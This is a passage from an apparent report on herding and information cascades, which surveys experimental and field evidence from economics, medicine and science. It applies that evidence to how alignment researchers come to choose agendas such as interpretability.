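Suppose everyone reasons correctly and can see all the earlier actions. The first person sets a cutoff of 0. If she plays A, her number was between 0 and 10, or 5 on average, so the second person should set his cutoff at −5. If he plays A too, his number was between −5 and 10, or 2.5 on average, so the third person's cutoff is −7.5. If the run continues, the fourth's is −8.75 and the fifth's is about −9.4, so the fifth person will break the run only about 3 percent of the time. An onlooker would probably see five identical actions and suspect a cascade, even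 though all five people were still using their own numbers. This is the herd without a cascade that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, which can be told apart from a cascade only by the cutoffs.

Asking an alignment researcher in advance which experimental result would make her leave her agenda would be the equivalent of asking a laboratory participant for her cutoff. If the researcher can name a plausible result, she is still using her own evidence. Otherwise, she may be in a cascade, or she may be staying because she needs the job. The participant has a reason to state her cutoff honestly because she loses money if she chooses it badly, but the researcher loses nothing by exaggerating her open-mindedness in a survey.

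Çelen and colleagues used the method to compare two ways of learning from others. Each participant saw the previous person's action, that person's advice, or both. About 40 people played each version, for 15 rounds. Advisers earned an extra dollar if the next person chose correctly, so they had no reason to mislead. In theory the advice and the action carry the same information, but participants followed advice much more readily, and they did better when they had it. A newcomer to alignment usually gets both, since she can see where people work and a mentor often tells her what to work on. Experiments in which people only watch each other may therefore understate how much she would follow others.

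### How strong the evidence must be

Someone who wants to be right should contradict her own signal once it is more likely to be wrong than right. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player did so only when the odds against her signal were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most players stuck with their own signal. In a 2008 draft, Weizsäcker reported that players in those situations earned 53 percent of what they could have, only slightly more than by choosing at random.

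Later work roughly halved the estimate of this bias. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) reanalysed mostly the same data, covering 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper with the same main title. Weizsäcker had used the draws that came up to estimate how reliable the signals were, although the players knew the true odds. In a situation that arose only a dozen times, a lucky run of draws can make following others look much more profitable than it was. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied Weizsäcker's measure to simulated players who judged the odds correctly but sometimes made mistakes in choosing, even these players seemed to rely too much on their own signals.

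| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong at which the average player drops her own signal | 68% | 61% |
| Correct choices when following others was better | 44% | 60% |

With the true odds, players earned 87 percent of the possible amount when they should have followed others and 93 percent when they should have trusted themselves. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call the players "moderately successful in learning from others" and cite one large experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared.

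Even the smaller bias is a reason not to assume that every crowd is a cascade. In the earlier worked example, private signals are right 70 percent of the time. If researchers with unfavourable signals join the crowd only 60 percent of the time, a newcomer joins with probability 0.88 when the agenda is good and 0.72 when it is poor. Each further joiner then multiplies the odds in the agenda's favour by about 1.2, whereas in a strict cascade further joiners add nothing. Each refusal divides the odds by 2.3, because only researchers with unfavourable signals refuse. One refusal therefore outweighs four joiners, but a headcount of interpretability researchers leaves out everyone who looked at the agenda and turned it down.

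The joiners in this example probably add less evidence than the calculation suggests, because people follow long runs more readily than short ones. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, estimated that even a long run of identical guesses contained no more information than two private signals. But long runs were rarer than the theory predicts. In 162 rounds with seven public guesses each, all seven should have matched 75 percent of the time but matched only 37 percent of the time.

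People may stick to their own signals partly for the sake of others. In an earlier experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer compared players whose guesses later players could see with players whose guesses stayed private. When the gain from following was fairly small, players whose guesses were visible stuck to their own signals more often, and the gap widened as the session went on. March and Ziegelmeyer concluded that these players were mostly being generous, since a guess based on a player's own signal helps later players. Banerjee's restaurant diners had no incentive to help those who chose after them, but some real people apparently do so anyway.

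### Well-informed people who give in

Most urn experiments give everyone equally good signals, but March and Ziegelmeyer's 2018 study gave some people better ones. In each of nine sessions, seven Munich students made public guesses using signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Eight others watched and guessed in private, and in one part of the session their signals were right 86 percent of the time. In that part, they should never have followed the crowd against their own signals. A run of identical public guesses, however long, gave odds of at most 4 to 1, the same as two ordinary signals, while their own signal gave odds of 6 to 1.

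Yet when contrary guesses outnumbered agreeing ones by four or more, the average well-informed student went with the majority. These students would have earned more without seeing the others' guesses. The same people relied too much on their own signals when those signals were weak.

Three further experiments changed what the students could see to find the reason. March and Ziegelmeyer sorted the students into conformists, who followed too much, and dissenters, who trusted their own signals too much.

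| What students saw | Conformists | Dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| The signals themselves | 14% | 32% |
| Guesses by computers that reasoned correctly | 44% | 16% |
| Guesses by other people | 34% | 49% |

Students followed earlier guesses most when they knew that these came from flawless reasoners, and were warier of other people's guesses, even though a flawless reasoner in a cascade reveals nothing about its own signal. A reputation for rigour could therefore make copying worse if newcomers treat each rigorous person's choice as a separate judgement, as Eyster and Rabin's naive imitators do. March and Ziegelmeyer cite a 2015 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker that found strong evidence of this mistake, and the average participant would again have done better by ignoring everyone else. But they also cite a 2017 study by Angrisani and colleagues that found no undue influence from early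 choices. Its participants seemed to believe that they understood their own signals better than their predecessors had understood theirs.

March and Ziegelmeyer report that earlier work also found longer cascades harder to break in many experiments. If real crowds also become harder to sway as they grow, contrary to the basic model, an agenda that survives bad news may have survived only because many researchers already followed it.

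### Eight worlds with the same songs

Urn games show how individuals follow others, but not how much following can change what a large crowd chooses. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

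The website randomly assigned some visitors to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors could not see the counts from other worlds.

If downloads had depended only on the songs and people's tastes, the charts in the eight worlds would have differed only slightly, by chance. To estimate the size of these chance differences, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured how much each song's share of downloads differed between the halves. The shares differed more between worlds than between halves. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, so seeing the counts made hits bigger.

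Quality, measured by a song's share in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. By analogy, an agenda's popularity would be decent evidence that it isn't among the worst, but poor evidence that it is the best.

In a second experiment, the worlds listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. A ranked list gives people a stronger signal of what others like, but it also determines which songs they try first, and they may never reach the thirtieth. Differences between worlds prove that people were influenced, but don't show whether they inferred quality from the counts, wanted to fit in or just started at the top of the page. Similarly, a newcomer who begins with the most popular reading list in alignment could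 end up in the most popular agenda because they read about it first.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the popularity chart so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

Salganik and colleagues also noticed that the more people know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, and the winner's success then looks predictable in hindsight. Someone who knew only one of the eight worlds would have had no reason to doubt that its top song was the best.

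### Stand-ins for a second world

Nobody can rerun alignment research from 2015 with different early enthusiasts to see whether interpretability becomes popular again. The nearest substitute would be to compare communities that had little contact, such as researchers who work in different languages, or university groups and the circle around LessWrong.

Comparing two communities would give much weaker evidence about herding than comparing eight. With the worked example's 25 percent chance of a wrong cascade, two separate communities that each formed a cascade would reach opposite verdicts 37 percent of the time. If each community instead had eleven members who judged alone and then voted, the two would disagree 14 percent of the time, so disagreement is only about 2.6 times as likely under cascades as under independent judgement. Eight communities would all agree 10 percent of the time under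 cascades and 52 percent under independent voting.

Music Lab's random assignment also gave every world the same kind of visitors. Real communities differ in their funders, computing power and training, and any of these could lead them to different agendas without any copying. Agreement between communities is a little easier to interpret than disagreement, provided that the communities really were separate. The language researchers who complain that interpretability trainees keep reinventing their methods are describing a partial separation. If the trainees hadn't read the older work, their arrival at the same methods is some evidence that the methods are a natural response to the problem, and weaker evidence that the methods make AI safer.

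One paper could also mislead both communities, or all eight. Music Lab avoided this problem because it measured quality by what people liked when they couldn't see others' choices.

### What urns and songs leave out

A download takes seconds, and a session of March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment lasted about 105 minutes and paid roughly €18. After every round, the students learned which answer had been right. An alignment researcher may spend years on an agenda, and nobody reveals at the end whether it was right. But those years also produce evidence. Someone who joined interpretability because her friends had joined will know much more about it after a year of running experiments, and she can then leave. An experiment in which each person chooses once can't show how often people correct a herd by changing their minds, or how often they stay because they have already invested so much.

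Participants also had almost no chance to explain themselves. Music Lab's visitors could not share opinions, and the advice in Çelen and colleagues' experiment was a single letter. Alignment researchers can give their reasons, which may include the evidence itself or an admission that they were mostly following someone else. March and Ziegelmeyer's students came closest to this kind of exchange when they saw the signals directly. That version had the fewest conformists, but even there the average student with a strong signal gave in to contrary evidence too early. Open discussion might therefore reduce excessive following without ending it.

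Expertise is the hardest thing to reproduce in the laboratory. *Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) compared financial market professionals with students in a cascade experiment, but the professionals knew no more than the students about which urn a ball came from. Senior alignment researchers may know more than newcomers about the question itself, which would make it sensible to follow them. The participants in these experiments also knew exactly how reliable their signals were, whereas a researcher who doubts a popular agenda has to guess how far to trust her own judgement. If students who knew their signals were right 86 percent of the time gave way to a majority of four, she may give way sooner.

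## How economists separate herding from common information in field data

Outside the laboratory, economists can usually see what people chose but not the private signals behind their choices. Observers of alignment research have the same problem, since nobody recorded what each researcher thought before joining an agenda. Financial economists have worked on this problem for decades, because stock market data include huge numbers of dated trades but almost no record of what the traders knew.

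### Clustered trades and "spurious" herding

In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) define intentional herding as an investor reversing a decision after learning what others decided. Herding is spurious when people with similar information and options act alike without influencing one another. For example, if interest rates suddenly rise, shares become less attractive and many investors sell at once, each in response to the rates.

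Investors can also appear to herd because they have access to different assets. Suppose a country bars its own investors from holding foreign assets, while foreigners can invest in both places. When interest rates fall abroad, foreigners buy the country's shares from local investors. Each group appears to be herding because its members trade in the same direction, although nobody copied anyone. Similarly, researchers inside AI companies can study the internals of models that outsiders can't access, and this alone might lead the two groups to cluster on different agendas.

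Many studies of financial herding use a measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced in 1992. For stock *i* in quarter *t*, it is

H(i,t) = |p(i,t) − p(t)| − AF(i,t).

Here p(i,t) is the share of money managers trading the stock who bought it, and p(t) is the average of that share across all stocks. The last term, AF(i,t), is the average gap between the two that chance would produce if the managers decided independently. Suppose ten managers trade a stock in a quarter when buyers and sellers are evenly balanced overall. If they decided independently, the share buying would differ from half by about 12 percentage points on average. If eight of them buy, the gap is 30 points, so the measure is about 18 points.

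Measured values are much lower. Bikhchandani and Sharma report an average of 2.7 for 341 money managers, mostly of American pension funds, 2.5 for 274 mutual funds, and 3.4 for nearly all mutual funds between 1975 and 1994. A value of 2.5 means that if 100 funds traded a typical stock, two or three more of them were on the same side than we would expect if each had decided independently.

A higher value would not have proved that the managers copied each other, because they might have read the same earnings report or followed the same rule. Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers, who studied the 274 funds, found that the average fund tended to buy stocks that had recently risen. Two funds with this habit will buy the same stocks even if neither has heard of the other. Funds that moved with the crowd also performed better, but the link disappeared once the economists accounted for buying recent winners.

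Bikhchandani and Sharma also point out that managers rarely find out about each other's holdings quickly enough to copy them stock by stock. They expect to find intentional herding in broader choices, such as which industry or country to invest in, because managers can see those more easily. Alignment researchers' choice of agenda is closer to this second case, since they can often see which agenda a colleague works on but not which experiments she is running this week.

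One response is to adjust for common information, such as interest rates, earnings and other news, and treat the remaining clustering as herding. But deciding which facts to include is hard, and measuring them all is harder. Even a perfect adjustment would not distinguish herding caused by cascades from herding caused by worries about reputation or by pay schemes. In alignment, the adjustment would have to cover every paper, model release and private conversation that changed several researchers' minds.

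Some details of the clustering hint at its cause. It is stronger in small companies' stocks, where public information is scarce and a manager has more to learn from other people's trades. Wermers also found that the stocks many funds bought at once did better over the next six months than the stocks many funds sold at once, which suggests that the funds were trading on real information. But funds that copied one well-informed fund would have done just as well as funds that each did their own analysis.

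### The reflection problem

Manski (1993) showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* that more data of the same kind would not solve this, and named the difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compares it to watching a person and their image in a mirror. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch forever without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

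The problem is easiest to see in an equation. Suppose an observer has data on researchers in many alignment labs. For each researcher *i*, the observer knows *yᵢ*, her weekly hours on interpretability, and *zᵢ*, her years of experience in training neural networks. Her hours might depend on her lab as follows:

yᵢ = α + βȳ + γz̄ + ηzᵢ + s + uᵢ.

The lab's average hours are ȳ and its average experience is z̄. The number β measures how strongly a researcher responds to her colleagues' choices, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. The number γ measures how she responds to their experience, which is a contextual effect. Experienced colleagues might teach her useful skills whatever they work on themselves. The effect of her own experience is η, the effect of anything the whole lab shares, such as a grant, is *s*, and the effect of anything else specific to her is *uᵢ*.

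Herding would show up in β. The trouble is that ȳ, on the right-hand side, is just the average of the quantity on the left. Averaging the equation over everyone in a large lab, so that the individual quirks cancel out, and solving for ȳ gives

ȳ = (α + (γ + η)z̄ + s) / (1 − β).

The lab's average choice therefore depends only on its average experience and its shared conditions. If researchers in one lab spend more time on interpretability than similar researchers elsewhere, the observer can attribute the difference either to their colleagues' choices or to the experience and conditions that produced those choices.

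An example with numbers makes this clearer. Set α and *s* to zero, and suppose that each extra year of a researcher's own experience goes with one more hour of interpretability, and each extra year in her lab's average goes with another. The observer could explain this by copying, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0, so that she adds half an hour for each hour in the lab's average. The observer could equally explain it without any copying, with β = 0 and γ = 1. Both versions reduce to

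yᵢ = z̄ + zᵢ + uᵢ

for every researcher in every lab. So does a third version in which funders give more interpretability money to more experienced labs. Data on a million labs would fit all three equally well.

A funder would want to know which version is true. Suppose a grant directly leads every researcher in a lab to spend one more hour on interpretability. If β is zero, the average time spent on it rises by one hour. If β is 0.5, the researchers also respond to each other's extra hours, and the average rises by 1/(1 − 0.5), or two hours.

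The data still rule out some answers. Manski recommends working out the range of answers they allow before adding strong assumptions. In this example, suppose the observer assumes only that researchers don't react against their colleagues' choices, and that experienced colleagues and shared conditions don't reduce interpretability hours in more experienced labs. Then β must lie between 0 and 0.5. That range is wide, but people on both sides of the dispute might accept the assumptions behind it.

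Even β is broader than herding, because it also includes payoff complementarity, such as the benefit of software that colleagues have shared.

The equation also assumes that the observer knows whose choices influence each researcher. In a 1991 draft of the paper, Manski proved that data on behaviour alone can't reveal this. The observer must already know whether a researcher watches her own lab, the LessWrong forum or the staff of Anthropic. Even if the groups are right and there are no contextual effects or shared conditions, the method works only if group membership and personal traits are moderately related. If everyone in a lab had identical experience, the observer could not separate a researcher's own experience from her lab's average. If every lab had the same average experience, the observer would have no differences between labs to study.

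Cohen-Cole (2004) replied that the reflection problem arises in a special case and disappears in a model where people respond to several groups at once. That model would fit a researcher who follows both her lab and an online forum, though an observer would still have to know which groups she follows. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Identification of Social Interactions*, a review of the field, that a mature "social econometrics" had yet to emerge.

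Economists have nevertheless made progress without relying on group averages. Some have modelled how people reason, and others have found situations in which chance or a fixed rule determined what people knew about each other's choices.

### Inferring herding from the order of trades

The basic cascade model assumes that the cost of joining is fixed, but in a stock market the price rises as people buy, which can prevent a cascade. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a share that will be worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability. If investors' signals are right 70 percent of the time and the first investor buys, the price rises from 0 to 0.4. A second investor with an unfavourable signal now values the share at 0 and doesn't buy. With a favourable signal, he values it at 0.69 and buys. He follows his own signal in both cases, and so does every later investor.

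Alignment agendas have no such price, but a crowded agenda offers latecomers less credit and fewer easy discoveries, which may discourage some of them in a similar way.

Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, used a model in which traders sometimes herd even though prices change. On some days, an event changes a company's value, and some traders receive private but unreliable information about whether it is good or bad. On other days, everyone trades for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. The informed traders know that an event has happened, but the market maker, who sets prices, does not.

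After a run of purchases, the market maker raises the price cautiously, because the buyers may have had no information. An informed trader gives those purchases more weight, because she knows some of the buyers probably had good news. If her own signal is only mildly bad, she may decide the stock is worth more than its price and buy it anyway. Herding in this model means trading against one's own information in this way.

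Cipriani and Guarino applied the model to trades in one stock, Ashland Inc., on 252 days in 1995. They found the model's parameter values that best fit the order of purchases, sales and pauses on each day across the whole record. In a 2012 draft of the paper, they estimated that events occurred on 28 percent of days, that 42 percent of traders on those days were informed, and that an informed trader's signal was wrong 39 percent of the time.

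On event days, an average of 2 percent of informed traders with bad signals would have bought anyway, and 4 percent of those with good signals would have sold. The highest figures for a single day were 11 percent and 29 percent. But in 30 percent of trading periods, at least some informed traders would have bought despite a bad signal, and in 37 percent, at least some would have sold despite a good one. In simulations based on these estimates, herding moved the price by an average of 4 percent of the stock's expected value.

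These numbers are more useful for the alignment dispute than a measure of clustering, because they leave out traders whose own signals agreed with the crowd. But Cipriani and Guarino inferred those private signals from the trades, using a model in which every trader reasons correctly about probabilities, which participants in laboratory experiments often fail to do.

If people without information tended to trade in waves, the model could also misclassify a run of their purchases as informed traders following each other. Cipriani and Guarino allowed for such waves in another check, and their estimate of herding did not fall. They also assumed that each trader acts only once. A fund that split one large purchase into twenty small ones would look like twenty traders, some of whom might seem to be following the others. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", that a conclusion becomes less credible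 as the assumptions behind it get stronger, applies here.

The matching data on alignment researchers would be a dated record of each time someone considered an agenda, including the times they turned it down. The record would have to include periods without important news, to show how often people change agendas for reasons other than news. It would also have to cover many separate episodes, as the 252 trading days did.

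### Showing diners what others ordered

An experimenter who controls what people see needs fewer assumptions about how they think. Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), in *Observational Learning*, worked with a chain of Szechuan restaurants in Beijing whose menu had about 60 hot dishes. At five restaurants, randomly chosen tables had a plaque listing the restaurant's five best-selling dishes from the previous week, and the other tables had no plaque.

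A plaque also draws attention to the dishes on it, and a diner facing a long menu may order a dish just because she notices it. At four other restaurants, the plaques therefore listed five "sample dishes" and gave no information about popularity. Three of the five were the restaurant's best sellers.

Demand for the top five dishes rose by 13 to 20 percent when diners saw the ranking, while the list of sample dishes had no significant effect. In a 2007 draft, Cai and colleagues analyzed 12,895 bills from the week of the experiment and the week before. They estimated that a top-five dish appeared on about 16.2 percent of bills at tables without a plaque, and that the ranking added 2.1 percentage points. The estimated increase was 3 points when they also compared each group of tables with its own sales from the week before.

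On the lower estimate, the ranking caused about one in nine orders for a top dish at the tables with rankings. The people who placed those orders would otherwise have chosen something else, so they were herding in the sense this report uses for alignment researchers.

The ranking had a somewhat stronger effect on infrequent customers, who knew less about the food, although the evidence for this was modest. One would expect this if diners were using other people's orders as information. Diners who saw the ranking also reported enjoying their meals more, so following the crowd probably helped them.

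Cai and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that diners were not trying to fit in. This is reasonable in a restaurant, because last week's customers were strangers who would never find out what the diners ordered. It would be much less safe for a doctoral student whose supervisor and friends will all know which agenda she picks. The comparison between the two kinds of plaque also depends on the restaurants being alike, because no restaurant had both. Diners without a plaque could still look at nearby tables, so the experiment measured the effect of extra information about popularity, which may be smaller than the total effect of other people's choices.

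A fellowship programme for new alignment researchers could collect similar data. It would give every applicant the same descriptions of the agendas, tell a random third how many people work on each, and highlight the popular agendas for another third without giving numbers. The programme would then record which projects the applicants joined.

### Refusals in a queue for kidneys

Nobody can randomise everything that matters, but sometimes an institution fixes the order in which people decide and what each can see. *The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2010) studies one such case, the US waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors. When a kidney becomes available, a points system ranks the compatible patients in the region, mostly by how long they have waited. The first patient is offered the kidney, and if they refuse it, the second patient gets the offer.

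A patient who is offered a kidney knows that everyone ahead of her has refused it, but not why. Privacy rules and the short time available make it unlikely that patients discuss the kidney with each other, and they have no reason to want one because it is popular. This setting therefore excludes several causes of similar choices that are hard to separate in most fields, including conformity and shared tools.

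Zhang studied 9,384 decisions by 338 patients in Texas to accept or refuse one of 275 kidneys. Patients accepted 2.9 percent of offers. After adjusting for the known features of the patient and the kidney, including how long the kidney had been in cold storage, Zhang found that each earlier refusal lowered the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 percent. On that estimate, 30 refusals would lower the odds by about a third.

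Spurious herding could produce the same pattern. If doctors could see a defect that was missing from Zhang's data, early and late patients would both refuse the kidney, even if none of them learned from earlier refusals. Zhang therefore looked at 58 pairs of kidneys, each pair from a single donor. On average, the 30th patient in the queue accepted one kidney and the 45th accepted the other, even though both kidneys had the same recorded medical features.

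This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney found a recipient sooner. Sorting creates a gap even if patients ignore each other. Suppose every patient accepted with a probability of 2.9 percent, regardless of what earlier patients decided. On average, about the 17th patient would accept the first kidney and about the 51st would accept the second. This is only a rough benchmark, since real acceptance rates varied along the queue, but it shows that a gap of 15 places could easily arise by chance.

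The better evidence comes from a statistical model in which patients weigh the kidney on offer against the chance of a better one later. Zhang compared a version in which patients learned from earlier refusals with versions in which they relied only on their own doctors, shared their doctors' opinions with each other, or all knew something about the kidney that the data left out. The version with learning from refusals fitted best.

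That conclusion depends on whether the model correctly describes what patients know about the people ahead of them and how they value waiting. Zhang also treats every refusal as a separate judgement. But a doctor may make the decision, and if that doctor has several patients in the same queue, several refusals could reflect one opinion.

Zhang's simulations suggest that patients would make better use of kidneys if they knew why others had refused them. Suppose the first patient's doctor thinks a kidney is excellent, but its tissue is a poor match for her. Her refusal makes the second patient more doubtful about the kidney, though knowing her doctor's opinion would have reassured him. Similarly, a researcher who leaves interpretability for a better salary may seem to outsiders to have lost faith in it.

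Comparable data for alignment would come from a funder or mentor who offered the same project to one researcher after another and told each how many had already declined it. The record would need to include the order of the offers and the reasons for each decision. Some projects should go to two separate queues of researchers, which the funder would label in advance to avoid the sorting problem.

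### Hiding other people's forecasts

The restaurant experiment added information about other people's choices. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) studied what happens when such information is removed from Estimize, a website where members of the public forecast companies' earnings. The site tracked what its users viewed, so Da and Huang could tell how much public information, including other users' forecasts, each person had seen before forecasting.

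Users who had seen more gave less weight to their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average of everyone's forecasts was less accurate. These users might have differed from the rest in other ways, such as knowing less to begin with, so Da and Huang had Estimize restrict what users could see, for randomly selected stocks and users. The average of the independent forecasts was again more accurate, and in November 2015 Estimize switched to collecting forecasts blind.

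A simple calculation shows how individuals can improve while the group gets worse. Suppose twenty people forecast a company's earnings, and each makes an independent error with a variance of 1. The error in their average has a variance of 1/20, or 0.05. Now suppose that all twenty first see the same earlier forecast, which is as reliable as their own estimates, and each of them sensibly settles on the midpoint. The variance of each person's error falls to 0.5, so everyone has improved. But every forecast now contains half of the earlier forecaster's error, and averaging can't remove it. The variance of the group's error is

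0.25 + 0.25/20 ≈ 0.26,

which is about five times what it was. The correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, so the effective number of opinions is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9.

The design assumes that hiding forecasts changes only what people know about each other. Someone who can't see other forecasts might do more research, and the group's average would then improve partly because of that extra effort. Users could also find professional analysts' forecasts elsewhere, so "blind" forecasts were not completely independent. Da and Huang could measure accuracy because companies soon published their earnings.

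A survey could collect comparable data by asking alignment researchers to rate several agendas and showing a random half of them their colleagues' ratings first. The difference between the two halves' ratings would show how much seeing colleagues' opinions pulls researchers together. It would not show which half was closer to the truth, because alignment has no equivalent of an earnings report to settle how much an agenda reduces the danger from AI.

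### What each design isolates and requires

| Design | What it isolates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model of trading (Cipriani and Guarino) | How often people act against their own private signals | An ordered record of choices from many episodes, and a correct model of how people reason |
| Randomly displayed popularity (Cai and colleagues) | The effect of learning that an option is popular, apart from the effect of noticing it | Random assignment, a comparison group that sees the options highlighted without popularity figures, and little pressure to conform |
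| Known order of decision (Zhang) | The effect of earlier refusals on later choices | A fixed order that everyone knows, visible decisions with hidden reasons, and a way to rule out defects that only the participants could see |
| Hidden or visible forecasts (Da and Huang) | The weight people give to others' opinions, and its effect on the group's accuracy | Random hiding, no easy way to find the opinions elsewhere, and a later outcome that shows who was right |

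## Evidence from how scientists in other fields choose and cite

Unlike most traders and diners, scientists leave a partial record of why they chose as they did, because they cite the earlier work they rely on. Their publications also go back decades, so an observer can see how a field changed after an influential member died, or whether its popular claims turned out to be right.

### Tracing a belief back to its data

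Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. At least 200 journal articles have stated that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg investigated the basis for those statements. He searched 766 papers and found 242 that addressed the claim. He copied out each statement with its citations and marked each of the 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical. He also noted which papers contained experimental data on the claim.

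Four papers with data supporting the claim had become authorities. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of the six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. Biopsy sections typically contain thousands of muscle fibres, but 28 of these patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper.

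Nobody had refuted the critical data, but authors left it out, and 95 percent of the citation chains that supported or discussed the claim passed through four reviews by a single research group. Some authors also misreported what they cited. One of the six critical papers found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Others stated as fact that the protein builds up before the rest of the damage, citing papers that had only suggested this. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which everyone who made the claim also acknowledged the critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

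Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Chains grew so much faster mostly because of how they are counted. If ten papers appear in turn and each cites all the earlier ones, 256 chains lead from the tenth paper to the first. The naive tenth chooser in Eyster and Rabin's model likewise counts the first person's signal 256 times, and a reader who treats each chain as separate support makes the same mistake.

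Anyone could apply the method to a claim about an alignment agenda, such as "interpretability tools can reveal deception that behavioural tests miss":

1. Write the claim as one sentence, narrow enough that a single experiment could count for or against it.
2. Collect every document that states it, including forum posts, company reports and grant proposals.
3. Copy the exact statement from each document and list what its author cites in support.
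4. Open each cited document. Note whether it contains data on the claim, only repeats the claim or doesn't address it, and whether its authors offered a guess or a finding.
5. Search by keyword for data against the claim, because following citations won't lead to papers that nobody cites.
6. Compare how often people cite the data on each side, and count the separate teams that produced it.

A second person should check some of the coding, as a colleague of Greenberg's did for 17 percent of the papers. The number of separate teams is then a rough guide to the effective number of opinions behind the claim.

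Greenberg calls the amyloid belief only "possibly" an information cascade, and his caution is warranted. Most people who repeated the claim had no data of their own to ignore, and many may never have heard of the critical papers. They deferred to reviewers who seemed to know more. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers did have contrary evidence, having also produced two of the six critical papers. Its members never cited one of these two, although they cited other experimental papers on β amyloid 104 times. But they were leading other researchers, not following them. Money may also have mattered, because funders favour proposals built on an established hypothesis. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals that relied on the claim and found distorted citations in eight.

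The case also exposes a weakness in the fragility test. The critical data had been in print for years without breaking the consensus, but the reviews never mentioned them, so the consensus's survival doesn't show that it was well founded. An observer applying the test should first check that the researchers know about the evidence against their view.

Greenberg examined a single claim, so his results can't show how common the pattern is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* found a similar pattern in a map of citations among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Believers in the operation cited each other heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations. Such maps can also miss influence. Authors sometimes learn of an original paper from a later one and cite only the original, a habit that *Detecting Invisible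 Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* treats as improper. The two citing papers then appear to have drawn on the original independently, when one followed the other.

### When a leading scientist dies

Citations also can't show who considered a topic and stayed away. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for such people by studying what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61 and while still active in research.

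For each paper that a star had led in the five years before dying, Azoulay and colleagues used an algorithm to find related papers by title, abstract and subject keywords. They treated each set as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields. They matched these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by living stars. Those papers had appeared in the same journal and year as the deceased stars' papers, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They then compared the change in output after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields. A general rise or fall in publishing would affect both groups and cancel out.

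After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The increase came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work there before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers took on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Non-collaborators also published about 38 percent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent of biomedical articles.

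Outsiders learn nothing about a gene from the death of a star scientist who studied it, so if they had stayed away because its questions weren't worth their time, they would have had no reason to come in afterwards. Their arrival suggests something about the star's presence had been keeping them out. Direct obstruction is an unlikely cause, because in the five years before death only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant proposals for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent scientist. After the deaths, output by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent in the subfields of the more heavily cited stars and by about 4 percent in the others, though the two groups of subfields may have differed in other ways.

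This deterrence changed what people worked on, but it isn't quite herding. An outsider who expects to lose a contest with the star has her own ideas, and she works elsewhere to avoid the competition, not because she is copying anyone. The star's success makes the topic less attractive to her, whereas in a herd it would make the topic more attractive. The newcomers' total output didn't increase, so they had moved effort from other topics. While the star was alive, some scientists had worked on those topics when they would have preferred to work on something else.

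The fall in the co-authors' output looks more like what would happen if they had been following the star. But they lost the star's ideas and skills as well as the star's example, and the data can't separate the effects of these losses.

A comparable study of alignment would need leaders who left for reasons unrelated to their agenda's prospects. When a prominent interpretability researcher quits because the results are disappointing, outsiders learn something about the agenda itself. Alignment also has too few leaders for such a study, since Azoulay and colleagues pooled hundreds of deaths to detect a change of 8.6 percent. They also don't assume that it is always harmful for leaders to deter outsiders. In a young field, a dominant figure may help people build on shared assumptions and methods.

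### Whether close-knit groups get things right

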